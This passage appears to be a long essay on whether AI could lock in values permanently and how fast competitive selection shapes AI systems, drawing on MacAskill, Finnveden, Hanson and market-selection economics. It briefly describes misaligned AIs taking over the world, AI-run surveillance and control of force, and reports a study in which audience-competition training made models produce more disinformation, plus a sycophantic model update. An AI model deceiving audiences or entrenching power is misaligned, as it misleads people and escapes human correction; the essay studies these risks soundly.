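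If the world's main powers agreed on a constitution that guaranteed elections and banned biological weapons, and wanted it to last, they would first need a record of what it meant. A written text doesn't cover questions its writers never considered, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. An AI that understood the constitution in detail and had the goal of enforcing it could answer new questions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret what they wrote.

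The AI's software then has to survive without damage. The institution can keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose that at each check, every copy has a 1% chance of having a particular bit wrong. With three copies, the majority has that bit wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With nine copies, this happens about once in 82 million checks. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent, which would be false if a meteor hit a building that housed them all. The institution would therefore spread the copies around the world, and eventually through space.

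Error correction can't stop an AI from changing its mind. To enforce a constitution, the AI has to keep learning about the world. If its values are intertwined with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new knowledge might shift them.

The main protection against this is comparison with the original AI. In a difficult case, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a judgement. Suppose that after 10,000 years people can copy themselves as software, and someone asks whether each copy gets a vote. The institution could start a hundred fresh AIs, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the answer. If they nearly all agree, the answer probably follows from the original values. If their answers depend on which argument they heard first, the institution could settle for a harmless compromise.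 For everyday work, it could frequently reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested state and have each one supervised by copies that had learned less and so had less opportunity to drift.

A very cautious institution could go further and forbid any thinking that might change its values, including most philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if moral realism is true, institutions that thought hard about ethics might all end up behaving similarly. Only an institution that refused some of that thinking could then preserve different values. So even if reflection leads to benevolence, a regime could prevent that outcome by forbidding the reflection.

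All of this requires an AI that has the goals its makers intended, and no one can yet guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem is easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race, because the institution would need only human-level AI and could ban rival systems and take as long as it needed to check its own. They expect that if people deploy powerful AI without solving the problem, misaligned AIs will end up ruling the world, which would be another way for the transition to fix the outcome.

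The last step is control of force. If loyal AIs run the army, the power stations and the civil service, nobody can bring the institution down by striking or refusing orders. People could still attack it, so it might assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $700 billion a year.

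Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could still let people vote. A constitution could be stable against coups, invasions and drift but still change whenever a majority of citizens wanted it to.

### How long it could last

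Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so without any economic or technological progress. The ageing Sun will kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, so a civilisation that lasted longer would have to move into space, which requires better technology than people have now. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

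They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid, but are less sure of those about aligning the AIs and preventing drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift.

The estimates also depend on large assumptions: that AGI exists, that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers support the institution, and that someone invests heavily in making it stable. They are estimates of what would be feasible under those conditions, not forecasts that anyone will build such an institution.

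### Other ways to prevent change

Two rival countries could use the same technology to enforce a treaty, much like the jointly built robots that Assadi discusses, and a single country could use it within its own borders. MacAskill describes several other developments that would each remove a cause of change.

Death is the most obvious one. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. The regime would then not need to find loyal successors. Bryan Caplan, whose warning about a totalitarian world state Assadi cites, wrote on the economics blog Econlib in 2005 that succession was the key to such a regime's survival. He considered anything that helps to solve that problem the great technological danger.

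Longer lives alone might do little to extend dictators' rule. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Copying is a bigger change, because an army of loyal copies would protect a ruler from coups as well as old age.

Values could also outlast the people who hold them. Today's parents can't choose their children's values, but developers will increasingly choose those of AIs, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's too. A dictator who could choose people's values would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely support the regime. This power could also be a problem in a democracy. According to an idea associated with the physicist Max Planck, science often advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress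 works similarly, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it could end that progress.

People may also learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, and others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove they would never hold a view their community finds abhorrent. Such a change is hard to reverse if it includes a desire to keep it, as when someone wants both to obey a certain teacher and to go on wanting to obey.

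New technology has often upset existing powers, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. MacAskill expects this source of change to disappear at technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. Long before then, better forecasting could help rulers avoid the mistakes that used to bring them down.

Competition between countries would end if one group gained power over the whole world. A world dictator could still give up power or think carefully about how to use it. MacAskill considers this unlikely, because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments and because people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

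Even without a single ruler, space settlement could make the first division of resources permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever owns them at the start can keep them. A rule of first come, first served would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, since MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. But even if their ownership were secure, the owners could still trade the resources or change their minds about how to use them.

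### Extending a short period of power

A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can count on only 10 years in power. During those years they find ways to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year.

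Whether such a sequence lasts depends on the risk in each term. The table shows, for three cases, the chance that the leaders are still in power. In the first row, every term lasts 10 years and carries a 5% risk of losing power. In the other rows, each term is twice as long as the one before.

| | After 1,270 years | After 10 million years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year terms, 5% risk in each | 0.1% | practically 0% | 0% |
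| Doubling terms, 5% risk in each | 70% | 36% | 0% |
| Doubling terms, risk starts at 5% and halves each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Doubling the terms makes an enormous difference over any period people can plan for, but the leaders still lose power eventually unless the risk per term also falls fast enough. In the bottom row, most of the leaders' risk of losing power comes in the first 30 years, so a regime like that would be easiest to stop while it still looked temporary.

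MacAskill suspects that people can already start such a sequence. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the United States were the first to build superintelligence and used it to enforce institutions with those values, the founders would have influenced the whole future, even though they had none of the technology that made this possible.

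Rulers have often wanted this kind of influence. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. People with better motives might also want to entrench their values, because leaving the future open risks letting fascists take over later.

Finnveden and colleagues add a more ordinary motive. AGI could speed up social and technological change so much that several decades of upheaval would happen in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to survive and keep their positions for a normal lifetime would then need a far more stable society than today's. Once they had put the necessary inspections and treaties in place, making that stability last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort.

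### How much this century might settle

Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, for a variance of 2,500. If this century's events moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the variance would fall by about a third. The century would matter a great deal, but later events could easily reverse its result.

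MacAskill expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is where he differs most from the wash-out objection, because it means the distant future depends more on which humans hold power and what they do with it than on whether humans survive. The estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and it depends partly on when AGI arrives. In August 2025, he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short summary of his essay, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three.

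### Would a locked-in regime really last?

An obvious reason to doubt that the transition will fix the outcome is that past regimes have collapsed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but the ball settles because of friction, and history would need something that plays the same role.

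In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, lists things that have prevented rulers from keeping society as it was, including death, the replacement of one generation by another, natural disasters, and governments' limited knowledge of what their citizens are doing. He thinks advanced technology could remove all of these, especially in a society of digital people, whose environment a government could reset whenever something important changed. This is a good reply to the argument from history, because the rulers who failed had none of that technology, but it doesn't cover causes of change that nobody has listed.

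Karnofsky is less confident that technology would end competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad. That threat might disappear if the first country to develop advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Otherwise, rivalry might favour the most aggressive and hardest-working digital minds and so produce the outcome that limit arguments about selection predict.

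Readers of MacAskill's summary raised a similar objection. One argued that some people would fix their values forever, but would then lose to people who could still change. Another pointed out that settlements around different stars couldn't communicate quickly enough to stay alike. Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer to each. An agent with fixed goals can still adopt new weapons and methods, so it need not fall behind. And settlements that start with the same error-corrected values could develop different customs while keeping their goals. These answers work only if goals can be fully separated from abilities, which is also an open question for the strategy-stealing assumption.

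Selection might also continue inside a world government. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it gets worse over time as people keep altering it.

Hanson developed the point in *Will World Government Rot?*. As programmers add features to a large program, its parts start to depend on one another in haphazard ways. Each change then takes more work than the last, until someone discards the program and writes a new one. Legal systems become more tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires fall. A world government might decay for the same reasons.

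Resetting an AI to its original values wouldn't simplify a legal code that had grown for 5,000 years. A regime could simplify its laws from time to time, as Justinian did with Roman law, or stop changing altogether. Even if it decayed, it wouldn't necessarily collapse. People abandon a bad program because they can write a better one, and customers leave a declining firm for its competitors. A world government would have no competitors, so it could decay for a very long time without being replaced. Hanson's evidence is therefore strong against a locked-in regime that works well, but weaker against one that merely survives.

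Hanson's larger worry is that people will create such a regime while trying to prevent one. In his book, MacAskill recommends locking in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls a paradox. Carlsmith also considers a central power strong enough to limit competition necessary against locusts, but Hanson thinks any such power would make values converge much faster than competition would.

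A regime could also fall to a disaster that nobody foresaw. Ord has estimated the risk that natural disasters destroy humanity at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect AIs to be much less vulnerable to such disasters than humans. The worst asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions do most of their damage by blocking sunlight and killing crops, but AIs could run on nuclear power. Diseases wouldn't affect them either.

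Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity. An attack that would do only local damage in a divided society might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised one. Keeping many copies protects against accidents, but if the copies are identical, an attack that works on one works on all. Lo and Zhao's model of AI populations includes the same danger. An institution could reduce it by using several different AI designs, though it would then have to verify that they all shared its values.

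Alien civilisations are the threat to lock-in that is hardest to rule out, since they could be more powerful than anything from Earth. Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth to face competition from them in roughly a billion years, and so denies that lock-in could last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that a meeting is probably billions of years away, but they count anything that lasts for millions of years as lock-in if it makes a large difference to the value of the future. By that definition, a regime that aliens destroyed after a billion years could still count as lock-in, even though it would be brief on the scale of the universe.

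### The same standards for lock-in

A locked-in regime is a stable long-run state, so claims about it must meet the same standards as claims about selection or reflection. Resets and supervision would bring the enforcing AI back to its original values after a small disturbance. This makes the regime asymptotically stable, but it doesn't show that the present world lies in its basin of attraction. Finnveden and colleagues leave that question open. They say perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals its founders could never change, and most people might reach similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough.

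Their most general reason for expecting lock-in is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society opposed to lock-in has to reject it again and again, while a few years under leaders who want it could be enough to bring it about.

If lock-in has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the probability that it has happened is 63% after a thousand years but only 2% after twenty. So this argument can't show that lock-in will happen during the AI transition. It also assumes that lock-in is permanent. If locked-in regimes broke down at the same rate, each would last a thousand years on average, and in the long run the world would spend only about half its time in one.

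The case for lock-in during the transition needs more specific premises, and MacAskill supplies some. He argues that even a small lead in an intelligence explosion could become overwhelming, because capabilities would grow faster and faster. The leading country or alliance could then entrench itself, and its leaders would have selfish reasons to do so, especially if they expected to live for centuries. Each of these claims is plausible but could be wrong. Rivals might stay close together, or the leading country's voters and courts might stop its government from using the technology this way.

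Karnofsky suggests that this century could be decisive even if nobody locks in a particular set of values. He distinguishes worlds that governments have locked in, worlds that competition drives in a predictable direction, and worlds that remain open to real change. An open world might need deliberate protection from dictators and unlimited competition. If people set up protections this century that lasted millions of years, that would also be a lock-in event, because it would rule out most other futures that are possible today.

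## How fast selection works compared with the AI transition

If lock-in happens during the AI transition, selection can change what AIs are like only until then. Nobody has watched selection act on AI systems for very long, so the best-studied evidence about its speed comes from financial markets. Economists have argued since about 1950 that markets get rid of people who make mistakes, and have gradually worked out when this happens and how long it takes.

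### Do markets get rid of mistaken investors?

The argument began with firms. Critics of standard economic theory complained that managers don't have the information or the tools to work out which decisions would maximise profit. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that this doesn't matter. A firm that acts as a profit maximiser would, even out of habit or luck, earns money and expands, while other firms lose money and shrink unless someone keeps rescuing them. Eventually economists can treat the surviving firms as if their managers had done the calculations.

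*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes how economists extended this reasoning to investors. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that people who were consistently better at forecasting share prices would grow richer. Their forecasts would then influence prices more, moving them closer to the shares' true value.

Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to expect profit-maximising firms, economists should study the selection itself, because it produces such firms only in certain circumstances. Sidney Winter tried to do this in 1971 with a model of how firms innovate, grow and die. He and Richard Nelson later pointed out that the most profitable way to run a firm may change as selection changes the market. For example, firms that copy their rivals' inventions may earn more than firms that do research, but the copiers will have nothing left to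 copy if they drive the researchers out of business.

Profit maximisers might not survive. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out money it could have saved for bad years, so it is almost certain to fail eventually. If new firms behave in varied enough ways, nearly all the firms left after a long time are ones that did not maximise expected dividends.

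AI trading systems raise a similar problem. *FinEvo* (2026), which simulates a market shared by several kinds of AI trader, argues that testing each strategy separately on past prices can't explain which strategies last, because the strategies affect one another.

For investors, Alvaro Sandroni, Blume and Easley eventually proved a version of Cootner's claim. In the economist Norman's summary, correct beliefs come to dominate if all investors are equally patient, at least one has correct beliefs, and markets are complete, meaning people can trade a claim on every possible future event. According to QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, the proofs also assume a standard form of preferences and that the economy's total output stays within fixed limits.

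### How long it takes

Even an investor who is guaranteed to win eventually can take centuries to do so. Suppose each year is equally likely to be good or bad for the economy, and two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility (a common assumption about attitudes to risk) bet against each other on which it will be. One correctly gives a good year a 50% chance, while the other gives it 60%. Each year, the second investor's wealth relative to the first's is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, which is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after a good year and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after a bad one. One year of each multiplies it by 0.96, so the second investor falls behind by about 2% a year on average.

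| Mistaken investor's probability of a good year | Disadvantage per year | Typical time to fall from half of all wealth to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 914 years |
| 60% | 0.020 | 225 years |
| 70% | 0.087 | 53 years |

Making the mistake half as large slows selection by a factor of about four, so a small mistake can last for many centuries.

Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) tested the speed of selection in a more detailed model with realistic numbers. When investors differed only in their beliefs, mistaken ones could not survive in the long run, but Yan found that their elimination was "excessively slow". He also found that survival depends on patience and attitudes to risk as well as accuracy, so if investors' preferences differ even slightly, someone who is persistently and badly wrong can end up dominating the market.

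In the example above, suppose the investor who says 60% values next year's spending at 98% of this year's, while the accurate investor values it at 95%. The mistaken investor keeps losing bets but is patient enough to save more, so their wealth grows by about 1.1% a year relative to the accurate investor's. After about 430 years, the mistaken investor would hold 99% of all wealth.

Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* models loss-averse investors, who mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain and so avoid stocks. In the calibrated model, these investors kept more than half of their initial share of wealth, on average, after 100 years. If they started with half of all wealth, their wealth relative to other investors' fell by less than 1.1% a year. At that rate, falling from 99% of all wealth to 1% would take more than 830 years. A 2% advantage in patience was enough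 to let them dominate instead.

These investors lost their influence on share prices long before they lost their wealth, because they chose not to buy shares and left other people to set the price. A group's share of a population can therefore be a poor guide to its influence. An AI system might similarly keep millions of users after it had stopped influencing important decisions.

Selection is faster when investors have more chances to be wrong. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. For a small investor in an economy of constant size, that is a disadvantage of about 0.12 a year, more than ten times the limit implied by Easley and Yang's result. In the two-investor example, if the investor who says 60% makes the same mistake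 about ten unrelated industries every year, the losses add up, and the fall to 1% takes about 23 years instead of 225.

The endpoint of selection is also less certain than the early proofs suggested. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička 2020) drops the standard assumption that ties a person's dislike of risk to their willingness to delay spending. Without it, investors with less accurate beliefs dominate the others or coexist with them indefinitely for a broad range of plausible parameter values. In a separate model by LeBaron, selection by wealth alone settles on forecasting methods that are far from the best.

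Evidence from real traders is consistent with slow elimination. *Learning Fast or Slow*, a study of the complete trading records of Taiwan's stock market, found that day traders as a group lost money after fees in each of 15 years. Such losses can persist even if each losing trader soon quits, as long as newcomers keep replacing them. Similarly, a fault could remain common among AI products if new developers kept making the same mistake, even if customers quickly abandoned each faulty product.

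### Counting generations of AI models

Investors can keep the same habits for decades, while AI companies release new models several times a year. For AI, the advantage per generation is therefore a more useful starting point than the advantage per year. A generation here is one round in which people see how existing models perform and base the next ones on those that did well.

Suppose each generation raises the odds of some trait by 10%. For the trait to spread from 1% to 99% of the population, its odds must grow by a factor of 9,801, which takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.1), or about 96 generations. That is about 96 years at one generation a year, or 16 years at six.

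| Increase in odds per generation | Years at 1 generation a year | Years at 6 a year | Years at 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 154 | 31 |
| 10% | 96 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 23 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 200% | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The release rate in the last column is plausible. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At that pace, a company would release about 30 models a year.

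But four releases may not be four generations. Models released a few weeks apart under the same name may have been built from the same base, before anyone learned much from how the others performed. Customers also need time to respond, so faster releases speed up this kind of selection only until customers can't keep up. If businesses review their AI suppliers once a year, they choose only once a year even if there are 30 releases, and a trait that gains 10% each time would again take 96 years.

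Selection can also happen before a release. During training, a developer may have the model generate many answers, reward the better ones and adjust the model, repeating this thousands of times in a few days. The number of rounds depends on computing power, and which answers are rewarded depends on the developer's tests, which may differ from what customers want. A trait that helps a model pass those tests can therefore spread much faster than it would if selection happened only between releases.

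### Redesign can be faster than selection

All these calculations assume that a trait becomes more common because models that have it do better than models that don't. Developers can also change the trait directly. If they retrain a model so that a habit appears in 99% of its conversations instead of 1%, they make a change in one generation that would take 96 generations of selection at 10%. In the Price equation, such a change belongs to the mutation term.

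When a company runs a model on its own computers, an update can also reach all of its users almost at once. The update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic spread this way in April 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week. Selection would have acted more slowly, because users would first have had to move to a less flattering competitor.

Blume and Easley similarly compare the speed of learning with the speed of trade. In a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from one another faster than they trade, so learning causes most of the change. In a busy financial market, wealth may move between traders much faster than they learn, so the movement of wealth matters more. AI companies can copy a competitor's popular feature in months, while a large customer may take years to change supplier. Imitation and redesign could therefore account for most of the change in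 AI systems during the transition, and selection between companies for less.

But redesign works best on traits developers know about and can measure. A fault nobody has noticed can keep spreading through selection, or as a side effect when developers improve something else.

### What competition has done to models so far

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured this kind of side effect by training language models to win over an audience and then checking whether the models had become less honest. Its title refers to Alexander's essay on multipolar traps.

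El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote competing versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who compared two versions, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. The simpler method trained the model to write more like the winner. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience had thought.

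On another 1,024 items for each task, the models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions in between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Share of messages with the problem, before and after text feedback | Qwen | Change in odds | Llama | Change in odds |
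|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | ×1.40 | 2.3% → 2.6% | ×1.14 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | ×1.17 | 23.0% → 25.0% | ×1.11 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | ×1.29 | 5.1% → 6.4% | ×1.28 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | ×1.17 | 1.0% → 1.4% | ×1.40 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | ×2.98 | 7.8% → 5.5% | ×0.69 |

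Nine of the ten figures rose. Some of the changes were subtle. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The abstract's figures sound more dramatic than the table's, partly because they are relative increases from low starting points. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these come from different models and different training methods. Llama with text feedback, which made the 4.9% gain, produced 26.2% more disinformation, so using matched figures doesn't make the result milder.

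If each further round of training had the same effect on the odds, Qwen's rate of social media disinformation would rise from 1% to 99% in about eight rounds, while Llama's rate of product misrepresentation would take 68. A round of training on a model this small probably takes hours, so even 68 rounds could fit into a few weeks. But El and Zou measured only one round. The effect might shrink in later rounds, or developers might notice it and train against it.

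The experiment also removed most of the penalties for lying that a real company would face. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review, and nobody enforced the American law against deceptive selling. Social media users may be less likely than customers to find out that a claim was false, so the experiment is probably more realistic for posts than for sales.

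The experiment also does not isolate competition as the cause. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and training a model on its own writing might weaken its honesty regardless of which version won. A third group of models, trained on versions picked at random, would have helped separate the two effects.

The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues did have such a group, so it gives a cleaner estimate of speed. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 14% a round over 25 rounds where the market fined wrong answers, and by about 5% a round where the researchers removed and copied agents at random. The difference of about 9% a round is close to the 10% used in the calculations above. But the experiment used 20 agents doing arithmetic, so the match shows only that 10% is a reasonable number to try.

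### How long the transition might last

METR, an organisation that measures what AIs can do on their own, has evidence for a short transition. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

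If that trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after just over six more doublings, in a little under two years. They would still fail at such tasks half the time, and the work in many jobs is much harder to check than software. The trend is therefore better evidence about when AIs could do most software work than about when they will do most economic, scientific and military work.

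In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what the models can do. A hospital, for example, may have a model that reads scans well and still need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

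The two views are compatible because METR measures capability, while Kapoor and colleagues are concerned with its effects. Together they allow for a transition of a few years or several decades.

That range matters a great deal for a slow process. The fastest of the published market estimates above is an advantage of 0.12 a year, the rate in Fedyk and colleagues' model. A trait with that advantage, starting at 1%, would reach 1.8% in a five-year transition and 27% in a thirty-year one. At the slower speeds Easley and Yang found, it would still be below 1.5% after thirty years.

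The length of the transition may matter less for selection by customers, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to replace one AI with another. A five-year transition in which customers reconsider their choice six times a year gives selection 30 rounds, and so does a thirty-year transition in which they reconsider once a year. In either case, a trait that gains 10% a round would go from 1% to 15%, and one that gains 50% a round would take over almost completely.

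Selection inside training doesn't depend on how quickly customers or institutions respond, so even a short transition could include thousands of rounds. Warnings about selection during the transition are therefore more convincing when they concern traits that developers' own tests reward by accident, such as skill at appearing honest, than when they depend on whole companies or countries slowly outgrowing their rivals.

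### When the advantage keeps changing

The same trait is unlikely to keep its advantage while technology changes quickly, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense as a criticism only if each war differs greatly from the one before. He argues that rapid change similarly prevents a selective sweep, the biological term for a favoured type spreading through a whole population. An institution that suits one level of technology may start to spread, but the technology changes before the institution can take over.

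Suppose an AI design's growth rate exceeds its rivals' by 0.5 a year for two years, then falls short by the same amount for the next two because the technology has changed, and this pattern repeats. If the design starts with 10% of the market, its share rises to 23% and falls back to 10% in each cycle. With a constant advantage, its share would reach 94% after ten years.

Changes in technology don't alternate so regularly. If each two-year period is equally likely to help or hurt the design, its odds rise and fall at random. A change as large as the rise from 1% to 99% then typically takes about 170 years instead of 18, and is as likely to be a fall as a rise.

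The economist Andrew Lo applies the same idea to financial markets in the Nautilus article *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin*. He thinks markets become efficient if the environment is stable and selection has a long time to work. When conditions change, investors may still be using methods that suited the earlier market.

Assadi uses this to explain why many practices that seem to disadvantage countries survive today. For example, many governments restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and less pollution would mean lower healthcare costs and fewer lost working hours. He admits that readers may disagree about this case. He argues that the survival of such practices shows that selection between countries is weak now, but is poor evidence that it will stay weak.

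Rapid change mainly disrupts selection for traits that help under particular conditions, such as knowing how to exploit one social network's ranking system. Selection can still favor traits that help in nearly all conditions, such as learning quickly or acquiring resources, and a changing environment may make quick learning even more valuable. If the AI design above also had a constant advantage of 0.05 a year, the ups and downs would cancel out over each four-year cycle, but the constant advantage would accumulate. The design's market share would rise from 10% to 23% in twenty years and to 94% in a century.

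A trait like that could have little effect during the transition and still determine what happens later. Assadi suggests two reasons why selection might become stronger after the transition. The first is that technology may eventually stop changing so fast, so the same practices would keep their advantage long enough to spread everywhere.

His other reason is that wealth may stop growing. Today, people in many countries have far more than they need to survive, so they can keep customs and principles that bring no competitive advantage. If a fixed amount of resources can produce only so much wealth, income per person can't rise forever, and population growth could push it back down to subsistence. Assadi thinks the modern period of plenty may be a short interval between two long periods of scarcity. With digital minds, it could end quickly, because software can copy itself much faster than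 people can raise children.

Neither development would make selection instantaneous. A trait with an advantage of 0.01 a year would still take about nine centuries to go from 1% to 99%, and a government could intervene at any point during that time. But stopping the competition later wouldn't necessarily reverse its effects. Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors themselves value, and people or AIs whose values had changed might not think anything needed reversing.

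## Whether different starting points lead to different outcomes

The two-type model of selection has two basins of attraction instead of one when a trait does badly while rare and well once common, so the trait's starting share determines whether it spreads or dies out. Languages, technical standards and business customs are often like this because they become more useful as more people adopt them. "Selection favours X" can therefore be true of such a trait in one population and false in another that differs only in its starting mix.

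### Two conventions and a tipping share

Suppose AI agents from many companies negotiate deals in pairs. They can write in plain English, which people can read, or in a compact code that saves computing power but that people can't read. If both agents use the code, each gets 3 points. If both use English, each gets 2. If they use different languages, the deal fails and neither gets anything.

Let p be the share of agents that use the code. If agents meet at random, a code user gets 3p points on average and an English user gets 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 40%, the tipping share. Above it the code scores higher and spreads, and below it English does. A population that starts with 45% code users ends up using only the code, while one that starts with 35% ends up using only English, even though its agents would all get more points if everyone used the code.

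The general formula needs four payoffs. Let a be what each agent gets when two code users meet, and b what each gets when two English users meet. In a mixed pair, the code user gets c and the English user gets d. If a is larger than d and b is larger than c, both conventions are attractors, and the tipping share is

p* = (b − c) / [(a − d) + (b − c)].

The convention that is best for everyone can have the smaller basin. Suppose two agents each get 5 points if both work on a joint project, but an agent whose partner stays away gets nothing. Working alone always earns 4 points. The tipping share for joint work is 80%, so a population in which three-quarters of the agents cooperate will still drift towards working alone. Economists call joint work payoff-dominant, because agents earn the most when everyone does it. They call working alone risk-dominant, because it is the better choice for an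 agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to do either. The code is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but a population can still settle on English if enough agents start out using it.

### Competition that goes in circles

Some populations never settle into a stable state. Carlsmith has pointed out that competitiveness may be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Which one wins can also depend on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but not on land.

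Rock-paper-scissors has such a loop, and a market of AI agents could have one too. Suppose some agents cheat, some trust everyone and some check every deal. The cheaters exploit the trusting agents, the checkers catch the cheaters, and the trusting agents outgrow the checkers because they don't use resources on checking.

In a simple model, each type grows at a rate equal to the share of the type it beats minus the share of the type that beats it. With 60% trusting agents, 30% checkers and 10% cheats, the cheats grow at a rate of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the trusting agents at 0.2, while the checkers shrink at 0.5. As cheats become common, checkers start to grow again, and once they have reduced the cheats' share, the trusting agents recover.

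The three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares stays constant, in this case at 0.018. The population therefore can't settle at a third of each type, which would make the product 0.037, or lose any type, which would make it zero. The shares cycle forever, and the starting mix determines how widely they swing. Someone who watched only while the cheats were spreading would conclude that selection favours cheating.

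The population repeats exactly the same cycle only if wins and losses are equal in size. If winners gain more than losers lose, the swings shrink and the population settles at a third of each type. If losers lose more, the swings grow until one type happens to die out, and the outcome depends on which type that is. The trusting agents take over if the cheats die out, and the cheats take over if the checkers do.

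### Rare mistakes and very long waits

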